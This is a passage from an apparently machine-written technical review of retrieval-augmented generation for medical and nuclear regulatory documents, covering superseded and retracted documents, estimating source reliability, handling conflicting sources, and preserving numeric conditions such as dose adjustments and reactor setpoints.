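Word matching did almost as well as the two-stage system on court cases because judges cite the case they overrule. The small difference between them could be due to chance. Results for nuclear guides that name the revision they replace may be more like those for court cases than those for drug recalls.

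Larger models did not help with the security advisories. In one family of embedding models, the score fell from 0.264 to 0.214 as model size increased tenfold. A reranker scored only 0.233, because the release note was rarely among the candidates it received.

The two-stage results are less impressive than they look because Bacellar had already paired each old document with its replacement, so the second stage succeeded whenever the first found the old document. None of the 159 release notes contained the identifier of the flaw it fixed, so a developer would need another source for those links. Every question also had a replacement to find, so the test doesn't show how often the system would wrongly treat a valid document as replaced.

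Drug records remained hardest because the questions named a disease but not a drug. Many drugs treat high blood pressure, so a question about "the drug" for it could refer to several of them. The first search found the intended label 77.4% of the time. When it found another drug's label, the index led to the wrong recall.

More generally, Bacellar expresses the chance of success as a product:

TCA = P(old document found) × P(right chain chosen) × P(latest version identified)

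A chain is a series of documents in which each replaces the one before. If the three probabilities are 95%, 90% and 95%, the system succeeds only 81% of the time.

The drug test also relies on the doubtful rule that a recall supersedes a drug's approval. Most recalls remove particular batches from sale and leave the approval in place. A system that applied this rule could show a pharmacist a drug as unapproved because one factory shipped a contaminated batch.

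Finding the replacement improved answers. Bacellar asked GPT-4o-mini whether each of the 159 security flaws had a fix, and the correct answer was always yes. The model wrongly answered no for 39% of the flaws when given documents matched by meaning, and for 16% when given the two-stage results. The two-stage results included the release note 97.5% of the time, so most of the remaining errors came from the model. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

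### Where the assumptions break down

Bacellar's proofs assume that documents replace one another according to a single, known relation, and that the system can tell what the question is about. The first assumption often fails in medicine. A cardiology society's new guideline replaces its own previous edition but not another society's guideline. A new trial can weaken the case for a recommendation without replacing the document that contains it.

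In nuclear work, date, legal rank and plant-specific exceptions have to be considered together. For example, a regulatory guide from this year does not override an older condition in a plant's licence. The subject of a query may also be unclear, as when an engineer asks how often to test a pump without naming the plant. Bacellar defines harder versions of the problem, with several relations or an unknown subject, but leaves solving them to future research.

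Replacement can also be partial, as when an amendment changes one paragraph of a regulation and leaves the rest in force. If an index records replacement only between whole documents, it will either keep the old paragraph or lose the ones still in force.

### Filtering before ranking

DeepKnown, the system that Wang and colleagues built for Chinese administrative documents, applies version and scope rules before it ranks anything. When a new file arrives, the system stores these details in separate fields:

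- **Identity:** issuer, document number and document type
- **Version:** issue date, effective date and links to earlier or later versions
- **Scope:** the region, period, and people or organisations that the document covers

The system splits documents by article instead of by length, so that a chunk doesn't combine two articles with different effective dates. When one document replaces another, the system stores a link between them instead of adding a note to the old document's text. The replacement usually arrives after the old document has been indexed, so a note would require new vectors for its chunks, whereas adding a link changes one record.

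Wang and colleagues chose hard filters because a close enough text match can outweigh any soft weight. For example, if a system halves the scores of repealed rules, a repealed rule with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.45 and still outranks a current rule with a similarity of 0.40.

DeepKnown guards against wrong labels in two ways. It excludes documents based on a field only if it extracted that field with enough confidence; otherwise, it uses the field only to adjust their rank. If too little evidence remains, it relaxes the filters one at a time in a fixed order.

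The order in which a system relaxes its filters matters. Dropping a filter on publication year may bring in an older but useful study, while dropping a filter on the plant could bring in another reactor's operating limit. For some questions, a developer should not let the system relax certain filters at all.

If the admissible documents are not enough to answer the question, DeepKnown abstains and states what information is missing. It decides this before the language model writes anything, by checking the filtered documents against the question's version and scope requirements. A model used to assess its own evidence might instead give the nearest plausible figure.

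### What the DeepKnown comparison measured

Wang and colleagues compared DeepKnown with Google's hosted RAG service on 200 questions, using about 73,000 candidate documents. A language model scored what share of the expected points each answer covered.

| Question type | Questions | DeepKnown | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provision contains the answer | 106 | 99.0 | 91.1 |
| Several conditions or documents matter | 81 | 96.8 | 86.6 |
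| The documents support only part of an answer | 13 | 92.3 | 73.1 |
| **All** | **200** | **97.7** | **88.1** |

The overall gap was 9.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7 to 13.8. The filters' contribution is hard to isolate because the two systems also used different language models, indexes and answer formats. Eight answers from Google's service automatically scored zero, six because they were empty and two because they had no citations. They account for 4 points of its lost score and may be unrelated to document versions. Wang and colleagues describe three of the service's seven substantively wrong answers in detail, but do not trace any of them to an outdated document.

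The researchers work for the companies behind DeepKnown and used their own process to generate the questions and expected answers. However, they fixed the sampling rule before seeing any scores and published the questions, answers and scores so that others can check them. An independent test that switched the filters on and off within one system would be more informative.

The test provides little evidence about abstention. Its 200 questions came from the 420 answerable ones in a benchmark of 460, so the system never faced a question it should have refused outright. The closest evidence comes from the 13 questions that could be only partly answered from the documents. DeepKnown got full credit on 11 of these and Google's service on six.

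### Keeping every version

Some questions are about an old version, so a system can't delete every document that has been replaced. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a setting called "bias" that was introduced in version 2.1 of the software library PyTorch. If someone asks for the setting's default value in version 2.0, the correct answer is that version 2.0 has no such setting. But an ordinary search ranks the 2.0 page last of seven, because the later pages discuss the setting and that page doesn't.

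VersionRAG stores each document's versions in order and tags every chunk with its version. A language model sorts each question into one of three types:

- **Content:** The system searches only the version in question.
- **Version list:** The system lists the versions it holds.
- **Change:** The system looks up a stored record of what changed between two versions.

VersionRAG has to store the changes between versions because a fact such as "added in version 2.1" may not appear in any document. It finds these changes by comparing consecutive versions when it builds the index. A physician could use the same method to find out when a guideline lowered its blood pressure target.

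Stuhlmann and colleagues tested the system with four language models. On 869 questions about software documentation, accuracy rose from 34–58% with ordinary RAG to 84–94% with the system. On 547 questions about amended UK legislation, it rose from 21–26% to 68–75%. The system still got at least a quarter of the legal questions wrong, so its answers need checking before anyone acts on them.

Most of the gain on software questions came from restricting the search to the right version. With one of the models, filtering by document and version gave 85.5% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for VersionRAG's graph without the stored changes and 94.4% for the full system. A hospital that only needs to find the right edition of a protocol may therefore not need a graph. The stored changes helped most with questions about changes that no document mentions, where removing them lowered accuracy by an average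 of 28 points.

Gaps in the archive made answers less precise. When the researchers kept only 26% of the versions, the share of answers naming the exact version in which a change occurred fell from 82% to 20%. But in 85% of cases, the system still identified the two remaining versions between which the change fell.

These results may not carry over to regulated work. Stuhlmann and colleagues generated the questions with a language model and included similar numbers of each type, whereas real users would ask some types more often than others. VersionRAG also treats versions as a single sequence, but two nuclear plants can properly use different revisions of a guide at the same time. It tracks version numbers but not the dates when provisions take effect.

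### Retracted medical papers

A retraction withdraws a published paper, usually without a corrected replacement, so the link from the paper leads only to a notice. Language models also don't reliably recognise retracted papers.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent articles, all retracted before October 2023. The models had no web access, but their training data extended at least nine months past that date.

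| Model | Retracted articles it called not retracted |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 88% |

Even when a model correctly identified an article as retracted, the detailed reasons it gave were usually wrong. In a separate set of articles from eight journals, the models wrongly described valid papers as retracted in only about 0.1% of their usable answers.

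That set happened to include three retracted articles with the word "RETRACTED" in their titles. Given the full text, the models recognised them as retracted in eight of nine attempts. Three articles are a very small sample, but the result suggests that models recognise retractions much better from a visible label than from memory.

Asking a model to look for serious flaws can't replace a label. When Thelwall asked the three models to look for "clear errors" in the method, all of them reported errors in most papers, and Gemma did so in at least 97% of the papers from every journal. A filter based on these judgements would remove nearly every paper.

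Retraction status has to come from outside the paper. PubMed marks retracted publications, and Retraction Watch keeps a database of them. A developer should regularly check the identifier of every indexed paper against such a list, since journals can retract a paper years after it enters the index.

A hard filter should exclude a retracted paper when the question is about treatment, but the system needs the retraction notice when the question is about the paper itself. If a journal has only published an expression of concern, which warns readers about a possible problem, showing a visible warning makes more sense than excluding the paper.

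Filtering out a retracted trial does not remove the meta-analyses that included it. They stay in the index with the highest evidence level, even if their conclusions depended on that trial. The system can flag these meta-analyses by checking their reference lists, but a person has to judge whether their conclusions still hold.

### The NRC's unfinished overhaul

The NRC is rewriting many of its rules at once. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, required it to issue the final versions within 18 months, by November 23, 2026. In March 2026, the agency still expected to meet that deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

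The main rewrite of the reactor licensing rules has missed its deadline and is still a proposal. Public comments closed on August 31. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on September 1, gives February 26, 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. In July, the Alliance listed December 29, 2026.

Other parts of the overhaul are further along. In November, the NRC announced a rule that narrows the work of its safety advisory committee (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The table shows how a search system should treat the main documents in early December 2026.

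| Document | Status | Use in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reactor rules, such as section 50.46 | In force | Use for what a plant must do now, along with its licence and exemptions |
| Main rewrite of reactor licensing | Proposed in July 2026 | Use only for questions about possible changes |
| Further package on licensing, decommissioning and oversight | Proposed in September 2026, with a final rule planned for March 31, 2027 | Use only for questions about possible changes |
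| Part 53, an alternative licensing route | Final rule published on March 30, 2026 | Use for applicants who choose this route |
| Rule on data from government demonstration reactors | Finalised in October 2026 | Use for applicants once it has taken effect |
| Rule on the safety advisory committee | Announced in November 2026 | Check publication and effective date first |

A final rule may not be in force yet. The rule on demonstration reactors takes effect 30 days after its publication in the Federal Register. The copy that the NRC posted before publication is headed "Final rule" but has only a placeholder for the effective date. Software that reads dates from this copy would have to get the effective date from the published version.

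A status page can also be misleading. The March 12, 2026 version of NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists a phase and a publication date for each rule. It labels one rule "Final" even though its publication date, April 1, was still in the future. A link on the date shows that a rule has been published, so if a system converts the page to plain text and drops the links, planned and published rules look the same.

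Some rules may end without a replacement. The NRC has added conditional expiry dates to parts of its regulations under its Sunset Rule. Controlling Authority Retrieval would keep an expired rule in the frontier because no later document replaced it. An index therefore needs end dates as well as supersession links, and someone has to check whether the conditions for expiry have been met.

Some of the older requirements will remain after the main rewrite becomes final. The NRC (2026) describes several of the proposed changes as options that applicants and licensees could use instead of traditional requirements. Two plants could then correctly follow different rules, depending on what each chose.

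### When the old version is the right answer

"Use the newest document" is a poor rule for either field. A better one is to use the documents that applied to the case on the relevant date. For a document d, a date t and a patient or plant p, the system should admit the document if:

start(d, p) ≤ t < end(d, p), and d covers p

Here start and end mark the period in which the document applies to that patient or plant. Suppose a hospital replaced a sepsis protocol on March 1, 2024, and a reviewer asks whether staff treated a patient correctly on February 10. The reviewer should apply the old protocol, although the new one may help explain what the hospital later changed. Someone treating a patient today needs the new protocol.

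The dates when a revision is in force depend on the plant as well as the document. If a plant's licensing basis still commits it to an old revision of a guide, that revision has no end date for that plant. The index should store the plant's commitment as a separate record that overrides the general "superseded" label.

If a question gives no date, the system can use today's date but should state that it did so in its answer. An engineer investigating an event from 2019 can then see that the system searched the wrong period.

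## When sources disagree: estimating reliability and resolving conflicts

Version control can settle a conflict between a document and its replacement, but not one between two current documents from equally respected institutions. A source prior would give both current documents the same weight, so the answer may depend on which one the search happened to rank first.

### One question, many handbooks

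Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, measured how often patient handbooks on organ transplants disagree. They collected 102 handbooks from 23 American transplant centres and 1,115 questions from places such as patient forums and medical charities. They used the language model Qwen3-32B to answer each question separately from each relevant handbook, or to state that the handbook did not address it. The 311 general questions applied to every handbook, while questions about one organ applied only to handbooks for that organ. The same model then compared the answers in pairs and gave each pair one of five labels.

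| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of answered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | The answers are compatible but differ in detail | One lists side effects, and the other also explains how to manage them | 57.3% |
| Consistent | Both make the same recommendation | Both advise against grapefruit because it interacts with an anti-rejection drug | 22.9% |
| Divergent | The answers differ enough to change what a patient does | One allows exercise at 6 weeks, the other at 8 to 12 | 19.8% |
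| Contradictory | The answers are opposites | One accepts living donors with an incompatible blood group, and the other rules them out | 0.06% |
| Absent | At least one handbook does not address the question | One gives dietary advice, and the other has none | – |

The shares come from a follow-up paper, *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026), which counts each of the 1,772,261 pairs once. The first paper reported 5.7 million comparisons, more than three times the number of pairs these handbooks and questions can form. In 91% of the pairs, at least one handbook had no answer.

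When both handbooks in a pair answered a question, they disagreed about one time in five. They disagreed much more often on some topics, such as dental care after a heart transplant, where 52 of the 97 pairs of heart handbooks with two answers disagreed.

Some of these differences are appropriate. For example, one kidney handbook specifies weekly blood tests in the first month, while a lung handbook specifies them every Monday and Thursday for 12 weeks. The two organs may need different monitoring. But disagreement was about as common between handbooks for the same organ, where the average rate per question ranged from 14% to 19%.

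The exact rate is uncertain because it depends on how the model judges the pairs. Two people labelled 200 pairs and agreed on 146, and the model matched them on 88% of those. Most of its errors involved pairs that the people had called complementary. When the same model had to choose a label before explaining it, it gave that label to only 4 of 40 pairs previously labelled divergent. *When Documents Disagree* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports an earlier run with a smaller model that put the divergent share at 20.8%, but that run used the same five labels and a model from the same family.

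A system that returns one answer could search only the handbook of the centre that treats the patient, an option Li and colleagues list. This would stop the system from mixing two centres' advice, but it would leave many questions unanswered, since 74% of the individual answers in the audit were "not addressed". Some of those questions were outside a handbook's scope, such as recovery questions put to a handbook for patients awaiting surgery. Reproductive health had the highest share of "not addressed" answers, at 82%. That topic includes when to stop mycophenolate, an anti-rejection drug that can cause birth defects, before a pregnancy. If a system answers such a question from another centre's handbook, it should name that centre and advise the patient to check with their own.

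### Estimating reliability without an answer key

When no document is especially authoritative for the case, a system could give more weight to sources that are usually right. Checking each source by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate reliability from the sources' own answers. These methods assume that a source is probably reliable if it often agrees with the others, and that agreement with reliable sources should count for more.

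Hwang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, apply this idea in a system called RA-RAG. Before anyone uses the system, it estimates the reliability of each source from a set of test questions:

1. The system gives every source a weight of 1.
2. It searches each source separately, and a language model writes one answer per source. If an answer doesn't match the retrieved text, the system replaces it with "I don't know".
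3. It groups answers that mean the same thing and adds up the weights behind each group. The group with the highest total wins.
4. It calculates each source's reliability, w, as the share of its answers that match the winners, ignoring "I don't know". With N sources, the new weight is v = N × w − 1.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the weights stop changing.

The table applies this to five invented leaflets that state how many weeks to wait after an operation before resuming an activity.

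| Leaflet | Lifting | Driving | Running | Swimming | Office work | Weight after round 1 | Weight after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In round 1, all votes are equal. A and B's answers win on the first four activities, but on office work "1 week" wins by three votes to two. A and B therefore match four winners out of five, so each gets a weight of 5 × 0.8 − 1 = 3. The other leaflets match two winners each and get a weight of 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1.

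In round 2, "3 weeks" replaces "1 week" as the winner for office work, with a total weight of 6 against 3. A and B now match every winner, while C, D and E match one each. A third round would change nothing, so the procedure stops.

When a user asks a question, RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and works down the list until it has four sources with a relevant answer, then takes a vote weighted by reliability. In one example, two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018 as the date a television series returned, while a third, with 0.89, gave November 2017. A simple vote would choose 2018, but the weighted vote chose 2017, which was correct.

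Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on general-knowledge questions, using simulated sources that supplied a mix of true and false documents. It beat simple voting and ordinary RAG, and came close to a version that knew each source's true reliability. In a harsher test, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. Simple voting got much worse once more than four sources were unreliable, while RA-RAG still performed well.

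With 1,000 sources available and GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, the system was 76.8% accurate when it consulted only four sources, compared with 78.0% when it took a vote across all of them. Consulting only four reduced the text it processed by 99%.

The researchers also estimated how often two politicians and a social media user made true claims, using Google News to check them. The estimates were within 8 percentage points of the rates that fact-checking had found. However, politicians' claims attract far more independent coverage than most medical or engineering questions, and the researchers acknowledge that specialised topics may have too few sources to compare.

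### When agreement is misleading

Agreement is evidence of reliability only if the sources reached their answers independently. Suppose that leaflets D and E had copied C. "6 weeks" would still win for lifting, but C's answers would win for the other four activities by three votes to two. C, D and E would each end with a weight of 4, and A and B with 0. The method would have ranked the sources in exactly the wrong order, and further rounds would not correct it.

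RA-RAG's main test could not reveal this problem because it did not simulate copying between sources. It defined each simulated source only by how often the source was right and how many questions it covered.

Database researchers have studied copying for longer. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, look for shared errors, which are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers because a question usually has many wrong answers but only one right one. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time and each question has five possible wrong answers. Under their formulas, two independent sources give the same wrong answer to 0.8% of questions. If the second source copies 80% of its answers from the first, this rises about 20-fold, to 16%. The share of questions both get right rises only from 64% to 77%.

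This approach has trouble detecting the kind of copying most common in medicine. Hospital leaflets often repeat a national guideline, and as long as the guideline is right, they share correct answers and few errors. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that copy detection fails when sources copy from a good source and can also miss indirect copying. If new research later shows that the guideline was wrong, all the leaflets will be wrong too, and software that judges truth by majority would count their shared error as correct.

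A developer can avoid some of this guesswork because medical documents usually cite their sources. If ten leaflets rely on the same guideline, the index can record that link and count the leaflets as one vote. Two guidelines that rely on the same trials aren't fully independent either, even if separate committees wrote them.

The method works worst when one new study is right and many older texts are wrong. Suppose the question in 2002 is whether hormone therapy protects the heart, and nine older texts support the claim while the new randomised trial contradicts it. If the test questions are all about this subject, the trial never matches the winning answer, so its weight is 10 × 0 − 1 = −1. Its vote would count against its own answer. It would also rank last in reliability, so RA-RAG would probably never use it.

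Treating the journal, rather than the single trial, as the source would help only a little. A journal with a reliability of 0.9 would have a weight of 8, but nine older texts with the same reliability would have a combined weight of 72. META-RAG's removal of dissenting studies carries a similar risk. A medical system should therefore rank studies by their methods and alert a person when a strong new study disagrees with the older consensus.

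Voting is even less suitable for nuclear requirements. A plant's procedures repeat limits from its licence, so 50 procedures with the same limit are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. If a licence amendment changes the limit, the old value will have a majority until the plant revises its procedures. Comparing documents is still useful for finding mistakes. If one procedure gives a different value from the others, an engineer should check it against the licence rather than assume it is wrong.

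### How source names affect a model's answer

Even if a system doesn't calculate reliability, the source names beside the retrieved text may influence the language model. Schuster and colleagues measured this influence with 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. They invented both the facts and the sources, so a model could not draw on prior knowledge of either.

They first showed a model two conflicting tables without sources and recorded the probability that it would choose answer A. They then added a source to each table and recorded the probability again:

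preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

If the probability of A rises from 55% to 80% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 25 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so that a tendency to pick the first answer would not distort the results.

Of the 13 models, 11 favoured both government bodies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, although popularity is a poor guide to medical accuracy. Most models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when it was available, even though they couldn't tell from the tables alone which fact was right.

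To test the effect of repetition, the researchers set a government source against social media users in three ways:

- **Two users, two copies:** Two users each posted the same table. The models' preferences shifted by an average of 34 percentage points, and all 13 now favoured the users' version.
- **One user, two copies:** The same user's table appeared twice. The average shift was 30 points, almost as large, although there was no second source.
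- **Two users, one copy:** A single table named both users. The average shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government.

The models were therefore reacting mainly to repeated text, not to the number of sources behind a claim. This matters in ordinary RAG systems because they often repeat text by accident. A collection may hold several copies of a leaflet, and overlapping chunks can put the same sentence in the prompt twice. Although paraphrased copies are harder to find than exact ones, developers should remove duplicates before the model reads the passages and list all the sources beside the remaining copy.

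Instructing models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. When a government source competed with a repeated claim that had no source, this training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model's preference for the government source also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so it kept 72.5% of its original preference.

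All 13 models are older open ones, and newer models may respond differently. The test also forced models to pick an answer without first reasoning through the conflict.

A later study in *The Lancet Digital Health* suggests that trust in official-looking sources can cause errors. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested 20 open and proprietary models on text that contained false medical claims. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), mistakes in realistic discharge notes fooled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations. The two kinds of text also differ in style, so the source may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that a model used in a hospital could repeat an error from a patient's record without flagging it.

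The order of the documents matters too. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six small open models 920 yes/no health questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it.

| What the model read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No documents | 82.4% |
| The correct page only | 91.6% |
| Both pages, correct one first | 82.5% |
| Both pages, incorrect one first | 71.4% |
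| The incorrect page only | 42.5% |

Reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11% and 25% of a model's answers. Putting the better source first may therefore improve answers even if the system uses its quality score for nothing else. However, this order did not cancel the harm from the bad page, as accuracy was no higher than with no documents.

### Labels that a model can use

A developer can put a credibility label beside each passage instead of relying on how a model responds to names. In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained models to use such labels when writing answers. Hwang and colleagues describe the labels as high or low ratings based on a source's reputation. They object that many sources have no clear reputation and that a good reputation does not guarantee reliable information.

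A high or low rating also doesn't show the reason for it. "Low" could mean that a study was small, that a rule is only a proposal or that a document covers another plant, and each needs a different response. Labels such as "randomised trial, women averaging 63 years old" or "proposed rule, not in force" let the model explain a conflict and the reader check the explanation.

Labels can help without special training, as they did when Li and Chen showed models each document's trust score. Less accurate labels may help less, and a wrong label could make a bad source more persuasive.

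### Choosing, presenting or abstaining

Once a system has found a conflict, it can choose the stronger source, present the disagreement or abstain. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, argue that the right response depends on why the sources differ:

- If the answers are compatible, the system should combine them.
- If one is out of date, it should prefer the newer one.
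- If one is false, it should disregard it.
- If opinions or research findings conflict, it should summarise both sides neutrally.

The last rule is contested. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) want a system to weigh conflicting studies, commit to one main conclusion, and list the opposing findings as limitations. A neutral summary of a strong trial and a weak laboratory study could be a good answer under the rule that Cattan and colleagues propose, but it fails under this one because it leaves out which study deserves more trust.

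In medicine, whether a retrieval system should choose one source or present both depends on how unequal the evidence is. A physician gains little from an answer that gives equal weight to a large trial and a case report. But if two good trials disagree, choosing one would hide the disagreement, which is what the physician most needs to know about.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 3,602 questions, each with two to four PubMed abstracts. The abstracts truly conflicted on 780 of the questions, and for these, expert reviewers had judged which conclusion was better supported. Even when the researchers told the models the type of conflict and how to handle it, the models' conclusions matched the reviewers' on only 4% to 34% of the 780 questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, and GPT-6.1 Terra reached 19%.

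In 69% of the failures, the model did not commit to a main conclusion. The stronger models committed more often, but sometimes to a different conclusion that one of the abstracts supported. Such choices made up 42% of the failures for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 29% for GPT-6.1 Terra. Some may be reasonable readings of the evidence, and the researchers concede that other conclusions can have partial support.

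These scores probably understate what current systems can do. GPT-6.1 Terra ran with reasoning switched off, and Gemini 3.6 Flash used only minimal reasoning. A language model also marked the answers. When a second model marked a sample of the answers on conflicting evidence, it passed 24%, compared with 15% for the first. Still, the instructions alone were not enough, because they made models more likely to take a position but also more likely to support it with unfounded reasons or contradict it later in the answer.

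Models were much better at abstaining when the abstracts did not address the question. With the same help, all four models the researchers accessed through online services abstained almost every time. Gemma-3-27B and its medical version, MedGemma-27B, abstained only 53% to 58% of the time, so medical training did not solve this problem either.

It is harder to know when to abstain if the documents do contain an answer but it may be wrong. A model's confidence is a poor guide. When Han and colleagues gave models only the incorrect page, keeping just the most confident answers made accuracy slightly worse. They therefore trained a separate detector to estimate r, the risk that an answer is confidently wrong, and combined it with the model's confidence, c:

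score = 0.5 × c − 0.5 × r

An answer with 95% confidence and a risk of 0.7 scores 0.125, while one with 80% confidence and a risk of 0.1 scores 0.35, so the system would favor keeping the latter. When models answered only about half the questions, choosing which answers to keep by this score rather than by confidence alone raised accuracy by 20 points when the models saw only the incorrect page, and by 10 points when they saw both pages with the incorrect one first. But the researchers trained a separate detector for each of these situations. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether a system's documents are misleading, and detectors did much worse in situations they weren't trained on.

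Each response has a cost, and the costs differ between the two fields.

| Response | Cost to a clinician | Cost to an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the stronger source | May hide a real disagreement or a treatment that suits the patient better | May give the general rule and miss an exemption or a stricter licence condition |
| Present the disagreement | Takes time to read and can make a weak study look equal to a strong one | Can make a binding limit look like one option among several |
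| Abstain | Delays a decision or sends the clinician to a worse source | Delays the work until someone checks the licensing documents |

Abstaining is often the least harmful mistake when an engineer is planning a change months ahead, since a delay is less serious than breaking a licence condition. A physician treating an emergency patient may have to act anyway, so a short answer that states how uncertain the evidence is would usually be more useful than none.

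When a system presents a medical disagreement, it should explain the likely cause. For hormone therapy, it could point out that women in the trial started hormones later in life than those in the cohort studies. It should then state which evidence better fits the patient's age, rather than leave the physician to work that out from a list of studies for and against.

When a question concerns a nuclear requirement, the system should give the binding answer first and present other views separately, so that readers don't mistake a study that supports a different limit for an alternative to the rule.

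Sometimes two of the plant's own documents conflict. If a procedure allows a pump to be out of service for longer than the technical specifications do, the engineer must follow the technical specifications. The system should still show both time limits, because someone needs to correct the procedure before another worker relies on it.

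## Exact values, technical terms and the right patient or plant

Even when sources agree, a system can give a wrong answer by quoting a number without its conditions. Someone who asks for a dose or a setpoint needs the correct number and unit for the correct drug or component under current conditions. Precision at 5 could be a perfect 1.0 even if each of the five passages gave the dose for a different kind of patient.

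### A number and its conditions

For a blood clot in a leg vein, a standard US dose of the anticoagulant enoxaparin is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours. The kidneys clear the drug, so when a patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL per minute, the dose is 1 mg per kilogram once a day. An 80 kg patient with a clearance of 25 mL per minute should get 80 mg a day. An answer that gives only the standard dose would double that to 160 mg.

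Equipment settings can depend on a reactor's operating mode in the same way. At many pressurised water reactors, a relief valve opens at about 2,335 psi at full power. When the reactor is cold, it has to open at a much lower pressure, around 450 psi at some plants, because the steel of the reactor vessel is more brittle. The question "At what pressure does the relief valve open?" therefore has two correct answers, so the system should ask which mode the engineer means or give both pressures with their modes.

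### How splitting a document loses the condition

A drug label might give the standard dose in a table and the kidney adjustment in a footnote. If the software splits the text between them, one chunk contains "1 mg/kg every 12 hours" and the next contains "once daily if clearance is below 30 mL/min" without the drug's name. A question about enoxaparin will then match the first chunk much better than the second. Overlapping chunks help only if the footnote is close to the dose. Splitting a long table can also separate a row from its column headings, leaving "2,335" and "450" without units or an operating mode.

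To prevent this, a developer can keep each table whole or repeat its headings and units with every row. Footnotes should go into the rows they modify.

References to other pages need similar care. *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that stores a report as a tree of chapters, sections and paragraphs instead of cutting it into chunks. When a paragraph mentions a table or figure, the software records the link, since the figure is often on a different page.

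### Numbers, negations and codes

Even when a passage's conditions are intact, an embedding model may struggle to distinguish it from one with a different number. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. Across 18 ways of writing the numbers, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on numbers such as 0.5 (62%) and no better than chance on four-digit numbers.

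The questions were about finance, but Deng and colleagues point out that blood pressures of "120/80 mmHg" and "180/110 mmHg" in a nurse's notes are also nearly identical in wording, although the second is dangerously high. Neither of the two models trained for finance beat the best general models. Training a search model on a field's vocabulary, as Atomic Canyon did with FERMI, may therefore not teach it to compare numbers. Researchers are developing retrievers for questions with numerical conditions, such as *NumColBERT* (2026).

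Negation causes similar trouble. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reverse one claim in each of about 63,000 documents. In a claim about a child's white blood cell count after an infection, for example, the model changed "will return to normal" to "often remains elevated". They then compared how retrievers scored each original and its altered copy. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, two embedding models scored the original higher 56% and 58% of the time, close to chance. BM25, the word-matching formula, did so 84% of the time.

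This result shows that word matching is more sensitive to small changes in wording, but not that it can be used to identify the true version. If a new guideline reversed an old recommendation by changing a few words, BM25 could consistently rank the old one higher.

Word matching helps most with codes. *Index Light, Reason Deep* (2026) gives the example of a search for the dimensions of "Bridge-A Pier-3". Documents about similar bridges have similar vectors, so a search by meaning can return documents about the wrong bridge, while a word search can match the two names directly.

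### Combining word and vector search

The system that de Costa and colleagues built for Ontario Power Generation's rate cases combines the two kinds of search in a weighted average:

score = α × meaning + (1 − α) × words

Suppose an engineer asks about pump P-101A. The correct page scores 0.90 for meaning and 1.0 for matching words, while a page about pump P-101B scores 0.92 and 0.6. Ranking by meaning alone would put the wrong pump first. When the two scores are weighted equally (α = 0.5), the correct page ranks first, with 0.95 against 0.76.

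*PILLAR* (2026) describes combined search as a standard feature of major search engines. It cites a 2024 Anthropic test in which adding BM25 to a search by meaning cut the rate of failed retrievals from 3.7% to 2.9%. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a study of searches through computer code, combined search beat either method alone. Search by meaning did better than word matching only when the question contained no rare identifier. Medical and engineering questions often contain one, such as a drug name or an equipment number.

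Many keyword search tools split text at punctuation, so "2,200" becomes "2" and "200", and "P-101A" becomes "P" and "101A". Storing identifiers whole in a separate field avoids this.

Neither kind of search can reliably match a clearance of 25 to the condition "below 30". Either the language model has to make that comparison after reading the full dosing table, or the developer has to store the threshold as a number that software can check.

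### Acronyms and jargon

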